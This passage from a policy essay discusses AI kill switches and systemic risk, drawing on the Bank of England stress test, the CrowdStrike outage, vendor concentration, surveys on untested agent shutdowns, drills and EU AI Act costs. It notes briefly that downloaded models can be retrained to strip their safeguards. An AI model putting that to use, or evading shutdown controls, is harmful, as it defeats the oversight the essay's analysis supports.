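The Bank of England (2024) did this in what it calls the first exercise of its kind. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, funds and other firms how they would respond to a hypothetical crisis lasting ten business days, then worked out over several rounds how their responses would affect one another. The firms' combined actions made the shock worse. Many funds expected to borrow more cash against their government bonds, but the banks would generally not lend it. The government bond market largely kept working, but the market for sterling corporate bonds seized up because firms wanted to sell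 faster than anyone would buy. The Bank concluded that tests of a single sector would have missed these mismatches.

The exercise took 17 months from launch to final report and relied on firms to predict their own behaviour. With AI agents, regulators could run the agents themselves in a simulated market, which would be faster and perhaps more reliable. *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements with the British and German central banks, is building such a simulation with language models as portfolio managers. Breeden said that work of this kind could also explore whether markets need a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown.

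The Bank of England is considering turmoil caused by AI as the scenario for its next system-wide exercise, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), but it had not decided by October. There may still be time to run such a test before broadly autonomous agents become common. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that only 2% of firms that answered the full version of a UK survey had deployed agents with broad autonomy, although 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions.

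### One component on millions of machines

A safeguard used on many systems can become a fault they all share. CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and watches for attacks. No law required anyone to buy Falcon, but some rules, including a 2021 US executive order that covers federal agencies, require software of its kind. Falcon uses AI, but the file that failed on 19 July 2024 contained ordinary pattern-matching instructions.

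CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through. The instructions could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20. This caused no problems for months because every earlier file accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never checked it. When the new file made Falcon check that position, it tried to read a value that did not exist, and the computer crashed.

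Several checks should have prevented this. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 cases, all of which accepted any value in the 21st position. A separate validation program examined the new file but assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Microsoft's certification programme had tested Falcon, but only with the files that existed at the time, so the certificate did not cover a file CrowdStrike sent out later. A legal duty to validate and certify security software might have changed nothing, since CrowdStrike was already doing both.

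The crash affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and government agencies. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that crashed every time they started could not easily download the fix. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* describes how staff often had to repair computers one at a time. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows to come back online.

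Staged release would have contained most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. However, the remaining 99% would have to wait an hour longer for protection against a new attack. Breeden warns that attackers can study a security update to find the weakness it corrects, so delay can be dangerous too. An hour's delay seems reasonable for most updates. Staged release helps less with faults that appear slowly, such as bias in a lending model, which might take two months to show.

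Diversity also limits the damage. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes, and kept working. Suppose a security product has a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables every machine it runs on. A hospital that uses one product has a 1% chance of losing all its computers. If it uses two unrelated products on half its computers each, it has about a 2% chance of losing half and only a 0.01% chance of losing all of them. The average loss is the same, but a hospital can function much better with half its computers than with none. However, it must pay for two products and train staff to use both, and the benefit shrinks if the same cause can make both products fail.

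AI may be moving in the other direction. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that three companies account for 54% of UK financial firms' relationships with suppliers of AI models accessed online. For cloud computing, the top three account for 79%. These figures count relationships, not how much firms depend on each one, so they give only a rough idea of what one failure would do. A mandatory kill switch could disrupt many firms at once, as a faulty update can, if they all relied on the model it stopped. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, makes a similar point about a precautionary shutdown of any shared service. Breeden has raised the possibility of requiring the most important firms to have completely separate backup systems.

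### Systems that a mandate does not reach

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Breeden said that downloadable models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. If that is right, a mandate that covered only hosted models might keep a dangerous new ability under control for about half a year. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro, in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

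Rules for foreign services are easier to write than to enforce. The EU AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that sell their systems there, but a European authority has limited power over a company with no staff or assets in Europe. It could block the service, but that would also cut off the customers who depend on it. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has called for more international cooperation on testing AI models, especially with China.

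Regulators can reach the owners of old equipment, but those owners may be unable to change it. Industrial controllers often stay in service for 20 years or more, and many execute any correctly formatted command. New rules commonly exempt equipment already installed, as the EU and Texas have done. The German refit shows that a government can require changes to installed equipment if it is willing to make someone pay for them.

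Duties on infrastructure operators close much of this gap. A water company has an address, a licence and equipment that an inspector can visit. If it must refuse any command that would raise the pressure above 8 bar, that limit applies whether the command came from an American model, a downloaded one or an employee. The company can protect an old controller by placing a newer device in front of it to check each command, as long as nobody can reach the controller by another route.

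Design mandates are less useful where the danger lies inside a service that the operator buys. Lewis Silkin reports that other companies supply 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms consider most important. A large bank can demand the right to audit a supplier, but a small one will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. The UK's critical third parties regime addresses this by letting financial regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly.

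Operator duties also cannot stop an attacker from using a downloaded model, but they can make an attack less likely to succeed by requiring operators to check who sent a command and to fix known weaknesses quickly. Criminals can ignore rules about how to build AI, so society will have to rely partly on defending their targets.

### Controls that exist only on paper

Controls may fail in use even when a company has installed every one required. ITPro cites a 2026 survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, which conducted the survey, sells security software and may benefit from alarming results. The figure also combines organisations that have no shutdown function with those that have one but have not tested it. An inspector who checked only whether a shutdown function existed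 would pass the second group. Lewis Silkin also reports that only a minority of UK financial firms had tested their plans for leaving a cloud supplier.

Aviation has the most experience of compulsory drills. Airline pilots must regularly practise emergencies in a simulator, in many countries every six months. In a 2013 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from this required training. The pilots responded well and consistently when an emergency came as they had practised it, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly. The study is small, but it suggests that scheduled drills teach people what to do once they know what has happened and give them little practice at noticing it.

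A hospital should therefore test its control over a purchasing agent without announcing the date. It could create a fake supplier with a bank account the hospital controls, have that supplier change its details, and let the agent start paying. The hospital would learn how long staff took to notice, whether the person on duty had the authority to stop the agent, and whether anyone remembered to cancel the payments already at the bank. It could compare the total time with how long a real thief would need to empty the account.

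The number of drills matters as well. If an override works only 80% of the time, four successful drills in a row are still fairly likely:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

so a hospital that tests every quarter has a 41% chance of finishing the year without discovering the problem. With monthly drills, the chance falls to about 7%.

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. The video service Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours. Netflix also practised losing a whole AWS region. When the DynamoDB database failed in one region in September 2015, ten years before the outage described earlier, Netflix had only a brief interruption and credited these exercises. This is Netflix's own account, but the outage was real, and it disrupted many other services that used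 the same region for hours.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms selected by regulators to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years, without advance warning to the staff who defend those systems. Three years is a long interval for a system whose model changes every few months. The UK has a similar programme called CBEST, and UK Finance reports that the Bank of England is considering adding AI scenarios to it. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, which should provide some evidence between tests.

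Testing a live system can cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. A sensible rule would let companies test a copy of the system first and then a small part of the live one. It would also require them to decide in advance when to abandon the test.

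### What the safeguards cost

All these remedies cost money. Nobody has yet measured the cost of the EU AI Act's design duties, because they do not apply until December 2027, but the European Commission published estimates in 2021. For a high-risk system priced at about €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these are 5% to 9% of the price. A customer would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

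Those figures leave out the largest expense for a small company, the quality management system that the Act requires providers to run. This is a set of documented procedures for design, testing and correction. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A company that sells 100 high-risk systems could spread the setup cost across them, at €1,930 to €3,300 each, but for a start-up with a single customer it would exceed the price of the product. The Act lets the smallest companies meet part of this duty in a simplified way. All these estimates predate the final law and the spread of AI agents, so real costs could be quite different.

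American railways have already carried out a design mandate. In 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required many railways to install positive train control, which does not need AI and automatically brakes a train if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal. The federal railway regulator expected the system to cost about $13.2 billion over 20 years, roughly 20 times its expected safety benefits of about $0.7 billion. The railways missed the original deadline of December 2015, and Congress gave them up to five more years. In May 2015, eight people died when a train in Philadelphia took a 50 mph curve at 106 mph. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the crash.

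Much of the expense came from adding equipment to locomotives and track already in service. This is a good reason to require simple safeguards before an industry builds without them, although the German solar rule shows that early requirements can go wrong. These two lessons conflict less for software, because a company can change a threshold in thousands of machines with one update, provided it sends the update to a few first.
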